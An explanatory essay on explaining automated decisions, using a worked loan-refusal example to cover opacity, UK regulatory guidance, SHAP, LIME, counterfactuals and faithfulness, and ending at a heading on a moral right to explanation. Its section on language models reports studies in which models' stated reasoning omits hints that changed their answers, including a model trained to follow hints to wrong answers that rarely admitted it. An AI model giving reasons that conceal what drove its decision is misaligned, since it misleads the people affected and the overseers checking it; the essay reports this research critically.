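# Explanations of automated decisions and who is answerable for them

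## Automated decisions, the people they affect and the kinds of explanation

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes or largely determines. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives two typical cases, a scoring model that refuses someone a loan within minutes and fraud software that shuts a driver out of a ride-hailing platform. *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, lists landlords, employers, courts, government agencies, insurers and police among the users of such systems. European data protection law reserves its strictest rules for decisions that no human meaningfully weighs. In practice an employee often signs off on the result, but how much that employee influences the decision varies a great deal.

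People who lose out in an automated decision tend to want reasons and someone they can question about those reasons. Both are harder to provide than they seem, partly because "explanation" can mean several different things that an organisation might give them.

### From past cases to a score, and from a score to an outcome

The designer of a lending model starts with records of old loans. Each record lists facts about the borrower at the time of the application, called features, and shows whether the borrower later repaid. A learning algorithm searches for a rule that predicts the outcome from the features. In a simple version, the rule is a weighted sum. The algorithm starts with arbitrary weights, computes a score for every past borrower, measures how badly the scores separate those who repaid from those who defaulted, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.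 It repeats this until further shifts no longer reduce the error. The designer then tests the rule on old loans not used in training, because a rule can fit the training cases very well and still do poorly on new ones.

The procedure finds regularities. If people who have moved house recently default more often, the rule will use that fact whether or not anyone knows why.

Suppose that a bank ends up with this rule, invented here and much simpler than a real one:

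**Score = 50 + 0.5 × income (in thousands of euros) − 10 × missed payments + 2 × years at current address**

The bank approves anyone who scores 70 or more. Mira earns 40,000 euros a year, has one missed payment on record and has lived at her address for two years. Her score is 50 + 20 − 10 + 4 = 64, so the bank refuses her.

The weights in the formula came from the old loans, but someone at the bank chose the cut-off of 70. With a cut-off of 60, Mira would have her loan, as would everyone else who scores between 60 and 69, including some who would never pay it back. A higher cut-off means fewer bad loans but more refusals of people who would have repaid. The right cut-off depends on how much the bank minds each kind of mistake, so training cannot determine it.

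The decision in this chain could be either the score or the refusal. According to the law firm Wiggin's *Automated decision making*, draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator defines a decision as "a conclusion or outcome reached after consideration or analysis" which may affect or influence what happens next. On that definition, a score could count as a decision even before anyone acts on it.

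### Who is involved

Mira is the decision subject, the person about whom the bank decides. The designer is whoever built or trained the model, such as an analytics firm that sells scoring software. The equivalent term is "provider" in EU law and "developer" in US statutes. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make decisions. A loan officer who types in Mira's details and confirms the refusal is the operator. One organisation can fill several of these roles, as when a bank trains its own model. A credit bureau that supplied the record of the missed payment doesn't fit neatly into any of them, although a mistake in its files would lead to a refusal just as a mistake in the model would.

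Each party can answer a different part of Mira's question, and there may be no one who can answer all of it. The analytics firm can say where the weights came from, the bank can say why it wanted the model and why it set the cutoff at 70, and the loan officer can say what went into the form.

Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* describes how Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model for evaluating teachers, in 2009, when only 8% of the city's eighth graders met the expected standard in mathematics. Mathematica Policy Research designed the model, and the city used its output as one factor in deciding whom to fire. The fired teachers could find no one able to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher who had lost colleagues, asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure without being able to explain it.

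### Why the workings stay hidden

A person in Bax's position may get no answer for several reasons. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems that classify and rank people, such as credit scoring. First, companies and states keep their methods secret on purpose. Second, most people lack the technical knowledge to follow an algorithm even when they can see it. Third, machine learning algorithms are opaque because of their character and the scale at which they have to work.

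A remedy for one of these obstacles can leave the others in place. Mira's trouble is mostly secrecy. The bank's rule has four numbers and a cut-off, so she could check it with a calculator if the bank published it. Now suppose that the bank replaces the rule with a neural network, a model that passes the features through many layers of weighted sums, and publishes every weight. Mira would be no better informed. She could hire an expert to make up for her lack of training, but the expert would find millions of numbers, few of which correspond to anything with a name. The engineers who built the network would have the same difficulty. Vredenburgh describes IMPACT as both complex and proprietary, so the teachers faced at least two of these obstacles.

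People faced unexplained decisions before there were computers. Vredenburgh opens with Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the police arrest without knowing the charge, and argues that a bureaucracy can be opaque in much the same way as an algorithm. That seems right, and it is a reason for some care in comparing opaque machines with supposedly transparent human officials.

### Explaining the system and explaining one decision

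An explanation can cover the whole system or a single decision. Mira gets a system explanation if the bank shows her the formula and the cut-off, which apply to every applicant. She gets an explanation of her own decision if the bank shows her how adding 20, subtracting 10 and adding 4 took her score from the starting 50 to 64. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of philosophy and psychology for computer scientists, calls an account of why a particular thing happened an "everyday" explanation and contrasts it with scientific explanations, which describe general relationships.

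Vredenburgh adopts a finer division, which the philosopher Kathleen Creel proposed in 2020. Functional transparency is knowledge of the high-level rules that connect inputs to outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the particular code produces its results. Run transparency is knowledge of how the program arrived at one output on one occasion, from the data it received. A person can have functional transparency without the other two. For example, Mira could know the bank's formula without knowing what programming language it runs in.

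Knowing the general rule behind a refusal can help people more than an explanation of their own case, though most would probably ask about their own case first. Vredenburgh's example is an Australian government algorithm that looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year. People with seasonal or precarious work therefore appeared to have earned money in fortnights when they had earned little or none, and the government sent out mistaken debt notices. Anyone who knows the rule can spot the flaw, but a claimant who saw only her own figures might have taken the error for a bookkeeping slip that affected nobody else.

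What the bank can explain also depends on timing. Before Mira applies, there is no decision to explain, so the bank can only describe how the system works and what may follow from it. That is still useful to her, since she could apply elsewhere or wait. After the refusal, the bank can explain both the system and the decision in her case.

### Causes, motives and reasons

Explanations can also be divided by the kind of "why" they address. Vredenburgh distinguishes causal, intentional and normative explanations. A causal explanation gives what brought an event about. An intentional explanation is narrower and gives the reasons an agent acted on, which are considerations the agent took to favour the action. In her example, Aruna is ill and so fails to collect a friend from the airport. The illness caused the failure, but it was not a reason Aruna acted on. A normative explanation gives the reasons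 that actually count in favour of an action, whether or not the agent acted on them.

The bank's formula has causes but no motives, so an intentional explanation of Mira's refusal has to be about people, either the managers who bought the model or whoever chose 70 and what they hoped to achieve. But Miller reports an argument by de Graaf and Malle that people ascribe human traits to artificial agents and so expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. If the bank wrote to Mira that "the system considered you a risk", it would meet that expectation without giving her a cause she could check or a motive that anyone had.

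### Justification, and the disclosure of code

To justify a decision is to show that it was right, or at least permissible. An explanation of how the decision came about may not show this. Suppose the missed payment in Mira's file belongs to another customer with a similar name. "Our records show one missed payment, which lowered your score by ten points" then correctly explains why the bank refused her, but the refusal is wrong. A reason that supports a decision may also fail to explain it. If the bank learns next week that Mira was about to give up her job, that fact would have supported refusing her, but it played no part in the refusal.

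Normative explanation is closer to justification, but Vredenburgh distinguishes the two. A public justification, in the sense used in political philosophy, offers sufficient reasons that all citizens should find reasonable. A normative explanation is less demanding. It states the relevant rule and some of the reasons why the rule, or its application to the case, is appropriate. The person who receives it may find those reasons poor, and letting her see this is part of its use. Vredenburgh mentions employers who use credit scores as a stand-in for trustworthiness. A rejected applicant who is told only that her credit score was the cause is unlikely to know what the score stood in for, or that the link is doubtful. If she is also told the supposed reason, she can challenge it.

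Official guidance does not always distinguish explaining a decision from justifying it. *What goes into an explanation?*, from the UK Information Commissioner's Office, states that the primary aim of explaining automated decisions is "justifying a particular result" to the person affected. The same page accepts that someone might read an explanation and conclude that the organisation had treated them unfairly, which is hard to reconcile with that aim. An organisation trying to justify itself has an incentive to pick the facts that favour it. A better aim would be to tell the person what happened and why the organisation thinks it acceptable, and to let them judge.

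Publishing the code differs from explaining the system. For a rule as small as Mira's, the two nearly coincide, which may be why people so often ask for the algorithm as though it were the explanation. But even Mira's code leaves out the old loans that produced the number 10 for missed payments, and the bank's reasons for wanting 70. The gap between code and explanation is far wider for a large model. An organisation can also explain a system quite well without releasing any code, for example with Vredenburgh's high-level rules. Code matters most to auditors and opposing experts, who can use it to test whether the organisation's account is true.

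### The six types in the UK guidance

The most detailed official attempt to classify explanations is *Explaining decisions made with AI*, by the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. It addresses organisations that use AI to make or support decisions about individuals. It describes six types of explanation, listed below with an example of what Mira's bank might supply for each.

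| Type | What it covers | What the bank might tell Mira |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons that led to the decision, in plain language | One missed payment and a short time at her address kept her score under 70 |
| Responsibility | Who develops, manages and runs the system, and whom to contact for a human review | The firm that built the model, the team in charge of it, and how to reach the reviewers |
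| Data | What data went into the decision, and how the organisation used it | Her income came from the form, the missed payment from a credit bureau |
| Fairness | Steps against bias, and whether she received equitable treatment | How applicants similar to her fared |
| Safety and performance | Accuracy, reliability, security and robustness | How often the model's predictions turn out wrong |
| Impact | Effects on the individual and on society | What a refusal means for her, ideally before she applies |

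Each type includes process-based explanations, which show that the organisation followed good practice in designing and running the system, and outcome-based explanations, which deal with a particular result. For fairness, the process-based explanation would cover the bank's tests of the model across groups. For the outcome, the ICO suggests checking whether someone with similar characteristics but a different ethnicity or gender would have received the same decision.

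Only the rationale explanation is about "why" in the ordinary sense. The other five are closer to reports on how an organisation runs its system, so calling them explanations stretches the word. The broader meaning is useful because a person who wants to challenge a decision may need to know where the data came from more than how the decision was calculated. It is also risky, because the ICO tells organisations that they may not have to supply every type in every case, and a bank could send Mira pages on security and testing without mentioning the missed payment.

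The responsibility explanation is the most unusual of the six. *Explaining AI decision making*, from the UK's Society for Computers and Law (SCL), reports an argument for it from the consultation on the draft, which is that it is clear whom to ask about a human's decision but may not be with an AI system. Under this heading, the organisation should set out who is accountable at each stage from design to use, including outside suppliers if it bought the system. It should also tell people how to ask for a human review, how long the review takes and what the reviewer will look at. It can give contact details for a team instead of naming an individual. This gives Mira somewhere to send her complaint, but it doesn't settle the harder question of whether the people who receive it can rightly answer for the decision.

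The guidance, published in May 2020, is advice and was never a statutory code of practice, as SCL's *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020) and ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Part 2* both state. After the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, the ICO added a notice that the guidance was under review and might change. The guidance was still on the regulator's website in July 2026.

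Its successors had not been published by late 2026. In March 2026 the regulator opened a consultation on draft guidance about automated decision-making (ICO, 2026), aimed at compliance staff and technical leads. Regulations that took effect on 12 May 2026 also require it to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Act (Code of Practice on Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making)*. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) says the code concerns organisations that use such tools as well as those that develop them, so Mira's bank could not leave the matter to its supplier. On 30 September 2026 the Information Commission took over the ICO's functions, with the same role and powers, as DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection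 regulator* (2026) announced. In November the Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described the code and the final guidance as forthcoming.

### What people want when they ask why

The ICO's six types describe what an organisation could provide, while Miller asks what people look for in an explanation. He surveyed more than 250 social science publications because he thought explainable AI researchers were mostly relying on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He argues that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a lay person.

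Miller's main finding is that explanations are contrastive: people ask why one thing happened rather than another. He calls the alternative the foil, and people often leave it unspoken. The answer depends on the foil. Suppose Mira compares herself with three other applicants who all got their loans.

| Applicant | Income (thousand euros) | Missed payments | Years at address | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
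| Mira | 40 | 1 | 2 | 64 |
| Jonas | 40 | 0 | 2 | 74 |
| Lena | 60 | 1 | 2 | 74 |
| Omar | 40 | 1 | 6 | 72 |

The explanation of an automated decision can depend on whom the person is compared with. Suppose a model approves Jonas, Lena and Omar but rejects Mira. Compared with Jonas, Mira was rejected because she missed a payment. Lena also missed a payment, so the explanation there is the difference in income. Compared with Omar, the explanation is that he has lived at the same address for four years longer. The model and the facts about Mira are the same in all three comparisons.

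Miller also finds that people rarely if ever expect to hear the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes from a possibly endless number, and certain biases affect their choice. Adults, for example, explain to children why a bouncing ball comes to rest without going back to the Big Bang. People also find statistics less satisfying than causes. Mira would not be satisfied to hear that applicants with her score default more often than the bank can accept, unless she also heard what causes the pattern. Explanation is also social, in that explainers fit it to what they believe the other person already knows, and that person can ask more questions.

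The contrastive finding probably applies to loan refusals too, but the preference for short explanations is less certain to. Much of the research that Miller reviews concerns how people explain ordinary events and each other's behaviour. In one experiment he describes, Gerstenberg and colleagues showed people colliding balls and tracked their eyes while they judged what would have happened without the collision. The participants' gaze followed the path that the ball would have taken, which is good evidence that people judge causes by imagining the alternative. A refused applicant has more at stake than someone watching balls on a screen. She may be angrier and more suspicious, and may want the full file because she does not trust the bank to choose what to tell her.

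### Why did the bank refuse Mira?

With these distinctions in hand, the question turns out to have a number of answers, all of them true.

The applicant scored 64 and needed 70. That explanation applies the rule to her case but gives her almost nothing she can use. Two causal explanations of the same decision compare her case with different alternatives, or foils. She missed a payment, and with a clean record she would have scored 74. She has also lived at her address for only two years, and after five she would have scored exactly 70. Computer scientists can generate such explanations automatically by giving each feature a share of the score or by searching for a change that would reverse the outcome.

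The cut-off of 70, rather than 60, is just as much a cause of the refusal as the missed payment, though banks are less likely to mention it in a letter because it points to a choice of their own. If the managers had raised the cut-off last spring to reduce losses, the intentional explanation would mention that aim. The training also helps explain the refusal, because borrowers in the old records who had missed payments defaulted more often, which led the algorithm to set a ten-point penalty. The normative explanation would add why the bank thinks a missed payment is a good reason to refuse someone, for instance that a loan she cannot repay would harm her as well as the bank. Mira may reply that a single missed payment does not show that she cannot repay a loan.

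Miller illustrates the social side of explanation with an imaginary program that labels pictures of arthropods. A user asks why it labelled one animal a spider instead of a beetle, hears that the animal has eight legs, and then asks how the program counted them and how it knows that spiders have eight. Mira could keep asking questions in the same way, but she would have to go from one office to another. The loan officer can confirm that the form shows a missed payment, but the credit bureau has to say whether she really missed it. The analytics firm knows why a missed payment takes ten points off her score, and only the bank's management can tell her why a score of 64 was too low.

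Nobody will give Mira all of these answers at once, so someone has to choose which to give. If the letter mentions only her address, she may wait three years for a loan that she could have had as soon as the credit bureau corrected its file.

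## How explanations are computed, and whether they are true of the model

A bank that receives thousands of applications will probably use software, rather than an employee, to pick the reasons for each refusal. Most such software produces post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method examines the model after it has produced a score and explains that score. Feature attribution gives each feature a share of the score. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to differ for the outcome to change. A bank can instead choose a model that people can read directly, which needs neither. Mira's refusal is a convenient test because her bank's rule is simple enough to check any explanation against it.

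### Dividing the score among the features

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, now one of the most popular attribution methods. SHAP is based on Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. In SHAP, the features are the players and the score is the winnings. The method starts from a reference applicant, changes the features to Mira's values one at a time, and records how much each change moves the score.

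In a weighted sum like the bank's rule, each feature contributes its weight times the difference between Mira's value and the reference value. The reference here is the bank's average applicant, who earns 44,000 euros, has 0.2 missed payments, has lived at the same address for six years and scores 82. Mira's income contributes 0.5 × (40 − 44) = −2, her missed payment −10 × (1 − 0.2) = −8, and her address 2 × (2 − 6) = −8. These add up to −18, the difference between her score of 64 and the average applicant's 82.

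The calculation gets harder when features interact. Suppose the bank takes off 6 more points from anyone who has both a missed payment and less than three years at their address. Mira now scores 58, while someone with the same income, no missed payments and six years at one address scores 82. If we change that person's features to match Mira's, starting with the missed payment, it lowers the score by 10 points and the address then lowers it by 14, because the extra penalty now applies. In the opposite order, the address lowers the score by 8 and the missed payment by 16. Neither order is more correct, so the Shapley value is the average over all orders, which is −13 for the missed payment and −11 for the address, with the extra penalty split equally between them.

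In general, for a model with n features, the share of feature i is

**φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]**

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the average score when the features in S have Mira's values and the rest come from the reference. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is the change in the average score from adding i to S.

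Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of contributions, only this formula has all three of these properties. The contributions add up to the score. An absent feature has a contribution of zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other features, its contribution does not fall. The proof applies only after someone has decided what v means, and in particular whom to compare Mira with.

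### The comparison decides the answer

Here are Mira's contributions against two reference applicants. One is the average applicant, and the other just passes, with an income of 38,000 euros, no missed payments and six months at the current address.

| Feature | Against the average applicant (82) | Against an applicant who just passes (70) |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −2 | +1 |
| Missed payment | −8 | −10 |
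| Years at address | −8 | +3 |
| Total | −18 | −6 |

Mira's address counts against her in the first column and in her favour in the second, although she and the rule are the same in both. Both columns are correct. The first explains why she scored below a typical applicant, and the second explains why she scored below someone who got the loan. The typical applicant and the successful one are different foils in Miller's sense, and a refused applicant probably has the successful one in mind.

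However, "an applicant who just passes" can describe more than one person. Someone with an income of 52,000 euros, one missed payment and two years at the address also scores exactly 70, and compared with that person, Mira falls six points short entirely because of her income. A bank that did not want to discuss how it treats missed payments could choose this comparison without saying anything false.

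Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Besides choosing the reference, someone has to decide how to fill in the features that are not yet in the set S. They can draw the values from all applicants, or only from applicants who match Mira on the features already in S. The two methods agree only if the features are independent, which they rarely are in lending. When the features are not independent, drawing from all applicants produces unlikely people, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years at one address, so Mira's explanation depends partly on how the model would score applicants who do not exist. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for researchers who report attributions. A letter to Mira would need much less, but it should at least name the comparison.

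### A simple model fitted around one person

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, replaces the choice of a reference applicant with the choice of a neighbourhood. Applied to Mira, the software generates thousands of variants of her application, such as one with an income of 43,000 euros and no missed payments. It runs the bank's model on each, gives more weight to the variants that are closer to her, and fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting scores. The weights in that sum are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for

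**ξ(x) = argmin [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]**

Here f is the bank's model and g is any simple model that could stand in for it. L measures how badly g reproduces f's scores, weighting each squared error by πₓ, the variant's closeness to Mira. Ω penalizes complexity, for instance by limiting the number of features in g.

If the software works directly on the three numbers in Mira's file, without the limit, it will recover 0.5, −10 and 2, because the bank's original rule is the same weighted sum everywhere. When the rule includes the extra penalty for a missed payment combined with a recent move, the result depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Each year at an address is worth 2 points if the neighbourhood stays within a few months of Mira's two years. In one that extends past three years, the penalty doesn't apply to some of the variants, so the fitted value of a year goes up.

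Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly nonlinear even for cases similar to the person's, there may be no weighted sum that describes it well. They suggest measuring how closely the sum matches the model and showing the result to the user. Even a rough approximation can expose a bad model. They trained a classifier to distinguish messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism, so the classifier had learned a pattern peculiar to that set of messages.

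### The smallest change that would have reversed the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining how a model's output depends on facts about the person, without describing the model's internals. In their example, an applicant who earns £30,000 is told that the lender would have offered the loan at £45,000. Mira has at least three explanations of this kind. A clean payment record or five years at her address, both already mentioned, would have been enough, and so would an income of 52,000 euros. Combinations also work, such as 46,000 euros and three and a half years at her address.

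To find a counterfactual, software searches for the smallest change to the features that flips the decision. Wachter and colleagues call the result the "closest possible world", but measuring closeness requires a common scale for euros, payments and years. Suppose the bank treats 15,000 euros, one missed payment and four years as equally large changes. Mira's three counterfactuals then lie at distances of 0.8 for income, 1 for missed payments and 0.75 for time at her address, so the bank will mention her address in its letter. If the bank instead treats two years as equal to 15,000 euros or one missed payment, the distance for her address rises to 1.5, and the bank will mention her income. Wachter and colleagues accept that the closest counterfactual may not be the most helpful one, and they suggest giving several, taking into account what the person can change.

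A major advantage of a counterfactual is that anyone with access to the model can check it by entering the altered application and looking at the result. It also lets the bank keep its formula secret. Wachter and colleagues also hoped it would give people grounds to contest decisions, but *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that neither counterfactuals nor LIME give sufficient grounds to overturn a decision.

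### Models that people can read

Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." Mira's bank could print its formula and cut-off on one line. She could then work out every counterfactual and compare herself with anyone she liked, instead of the person the bank picked. A short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant that ends in a decision, would also let her do this.

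A model can have a readable form and still be too large to follow. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can follow a weighted sum in which hundreds or thousands of features matter, even if they can see every weight. In the law review article *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, Babic and Cohen (2023) place models on a spectrum, from a sum of a few features to a network with millions of adjustable numbers, and doubt that anyone can state exactly where interpretability ends.

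### What it means for an explanation to be faithful

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately describes how the model reached its output. Ribeiro and colleagues use a weaker standard, local fidelity, which requires only that the explanation match the model's behaviour near the case being explained. The difference matters because two models can compute the same scores in different ways, and methods that only feed in applications and record scores cannot distinguish them.

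An explanation can also be faithful without being useful. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an explanation that repeats the model's output. If the bank wrote "we refused you because your score was 64", the letter would be faithful but would add nothing to the refusal.

Because outsiders usually have no independent record of what a complex model did, many researchers have instead checked whether different explanation methods agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work, and 21 of them had often seen explanations of the same prediction disagree. One recalled a loan denial in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The team then compared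 six methods on four datasets and eight models and found frequent disagreement. They also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or had no idea how to choose.

In some of these disagreements, both explanations are right. LIME gives +2 for Mira's time at her address because an extra year there raises the score by 2 points. SHAP gives −8 because she has been there four years less than the average applicant. This supports Sarpong and Commey's view that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct. *XALIGN* (2026), a tool for comparing explanations visually, treats agreement between LIME and two versions of SHAP as a sign that a result is not an artefact of one method, and disagreement as a reason to investigate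 before acting. That is sensible advice for an analyst, but it is of little help to Mira, who will see one explanation at most.

Other disagreements come from technical details. According to *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), earlier work had established that SHAP is sensitive to how the designer represents the features, and LIME to its random sampling. Sorting incomes into bands instead of using exact figures could therefore change the reasons in an applicant's letter.

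### What attributions cannot reveal

Suppose a more complex model converts income into points along a curve. Applicants get 15 points from income on average and Mira gets 20, so SHAP assigns her income a contribution of +5. The contribution is +5 whether the curve is rising or falling at her income, so Mira can't tell from it whether a raise would help or hurt her score.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this observation for attribution methods that are complete and linear, as SHAP is. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the score and the average score. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's contribution depends only on its own function. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide between two hypotheses about how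 the model behaves for inputs close to Mira's, such as that the score rises with income or that it falls. If the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, such as ordinary neural networks, no procedure based on the attribution alone can guarantee better results than tossing a coin.

The proof uses the fact that these attributions depend partly on applicants far from Mira. Changing the model's outputs for those applicants can give her income any contribution, without changing how the model behaves near her. Two models can therefore have identical attributions even if her score rises with her income in one and falls in the other.

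The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found errors in less extreme cases. For a very simple family of curves with one feature, they proved that the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and a half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of several real datasets and tested whether attributions showed if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. SHAP did little better than chance. LIME and other local methods sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. They suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. To learn whether a higher income would help Mira, for example, the bank should run the model with higher incomes.

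The theorem does not apply to linear models, and Günther and colleagues (2025, latest version November 2026) explain why a model's simplicity matters. They call an explanation informative if, for someone who already knows the prediction, it narrows down how the model might treat other people. If Mira knows that the bank uses a weighted sum, her attribution is very informative, because she can divide the −8 for her missed payment by the 0.8 that separates her from the average and recover the weight of −10. If the model might be a decision tree of any depth, her SHAP values narrow down nothing, because for any finite list of other applicants and any way of treating them, there is a tree that gives her the same SHAP values. If the tree's depth is limited, SHAP becomes informative again.

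Günther and colleagues prove similar results for counterfactuals. "You would have got the loan with 52,000 euros" describes the model's decision at a single point, and a sufficiently complex model could decide either way on any other application. If the bank can also guarantee that no smaller change would have sufficed, Mira learns that the model would refuse every application closer to hers than that one. Günther and colleagues therefore recommend adding information about how stable the model is, which seems more promising than another attribution method.

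Even a perfectly accurate attribution describes only one model, and the bank could easily have ended up with another. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) holds SHAP fixed, varies the type of model, and finds different attributions even where the models make the same predictions. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a short, computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to the model, stable when the designer retrains it, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. Their credit example is income and the debt-to-income ratio. Because the two carry much of the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and the next an equally good model that relies more on the ratio. A faithful ranking would have to change between the two models, but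 a stable one would have to stay the same, and a complete one could not rank the two features equally.

Rankings were unstable in this way for 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They recommend averaging over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where two features are interchangeable. That makes sense for a bank that wants to know what matters in lending generally. It is less suitable for Mira's letter, because the bank used only one of those models to refuse her, and the average would partly reflect models it never used.

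### The case for readable models only

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin drew the more radical conclusion that when a decision matters, designers should build a model that people can read in the first place. She argues that an approximation such as LIME's is a second model, which the bank could use in place of the original if the two matched everywhere. Otherwise, the approximation is wrong about some people, who have no way of knowing. Rudin also disputes that readable models are much less accurate, at least for data such as credit records, where each feature has a clear meaning.

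Babic and Cohen object that post-hoc explanations give people a false sense of understanding, which they call "fool's gold". They imagine a law school that uses a neural network to admit students based on their college grades and their score on the LSAT, an admission test. The school explains the decisions with a straight line that approximates the network's curved boundary between admission and rejection. The line fits well near the middle, but at an LSAT score of 175 it puts the required grade average at about 3.0, when the network requires 3.4. A rejected student with that score who trusted the explanation would aim for too low a grade average.

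Babic and Cohen also compare such explanations to a clerk who has to tell a prisoner why the judge denied parole. The clerk notices that, in that morning's cases, everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and gives the prisoner's lack of one as the reason. The pattern is real, but the clerk doesn't know whether it influenced the judge. In Babic and Cohen's view, the explanation is insincere, and if everyone who got parole had worn a blue T-shirt, citing that would have summarized the morning's decisions just as well.

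The comparison is unfair to LIME in one respect, because the clerk can only look at past cases, whereas LIME runs the model on altered ones. If the clerk could show the judge the same prisoner in a different shirt, the clerk would soon see that the T-shirt theory was wrong. The law school example is harder to answer, because there the explanation fails at what the student wants to use it for. Rudin's dilemma applies more to approximations than to counterfactuals, which are true statements about the original model, not replacements for it.

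Another reply, which Babic and Cohen discuss, comes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. She argues that a refused borrower needs a legitimate reason consistent with the facts, even if it isn't the one that produced the decision. Low income would be an acceptable reason if the applicant's income really was low. Babic and Cohen answer with the example of a man whose date turns him down because, she says, she only goes out with men over six feet. He later sees her with someone who is five foot eight. Height may be a permissible reason, but he would rightly feel misled. Babic and Cohen seem to be right on this point, because if the bank blames Mira's income when her missed payment made the difference, she may spend a year looking for a better job instead of checking her credit file.

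Readable models may also be less accurate, which is a more serious difficulty. In Babic and Cohen's invented data, the readable model misjudges 9 of 150 students and the network 6. Babic and Cohen accept that in some fields, such as medicine, the loss of accuracy may sometimes be too great. They ask only that organisations choose openly between accuracy and readability instead of pretending that a post-hoc explanation removes the need to choose. Rudin would require more evidence that any accuracy is lost. When a bank's decisions rest on a few dozen well-understood features, it seems reasonable to make the bank show that a complex model does better before allowing it to use one.

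### Language models that give their own reasons

A language model can make a decision and explain it in the same response. A bank could give one Mira's file, ask for a decision with reasons, and receive a fluent paragraph about her payment history. The model generates that paragraph the same way it generates any other text, and the reasons in it may have had nothing to do with the decision, even if they are plausible and read like a loan officer's memory of her own thinking.

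Researchers can test this by introducing a known influence on a model's answer and checking whether its stated reasoning mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did so in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. They also trained a model on six tasks that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. It learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in five of them it acknowledged the hint in under 2% of cases.

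Planted hints are artificial, and a model might have left them out of its explanation because they seemed irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore used ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). For example, they asked models whether one thing was larger than another, and then whether the second was larger than the first. A model that answers yes both times, with a plausible argument each time, cannot have based both answers on those arguments. GPT-4o mini systematically contradicted itself on 13% of the pairs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on only 0.04% when allowed to reason at length.

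The same Claude model did very well on one test and poorly on the other. The most likely explanation is that the tests detect different faults. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for reasons that contradict each other, while Chen and colleagues looked for influences that the reasons leave out. The second fault is more worrying in Mira's case, because a letter can be coherent and accurate about her file and still omit the factor that changed the outcome. Newer models have since replaced those used in both experiments, so the rates may well have changed.

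A bank can test the model's explanation by deleting the missed payment from Mira's file and running the model again, several times if the answers vary. If the model still rejects her application, the refusal did not depend on the missed payment, however prominently the letter mentions it.

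## Whether people are morally owed an explanation

Philosophers disagree about whether Mira's bank has a moral duty to give her an accurate explanation if it can, whatever the law requires. Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* gives the most detailed argument that it does. Critics have disputed several parts of the argument, and some philosophers accept its conclusion but prefer other grounds for it.

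### Vredenburgh's argument

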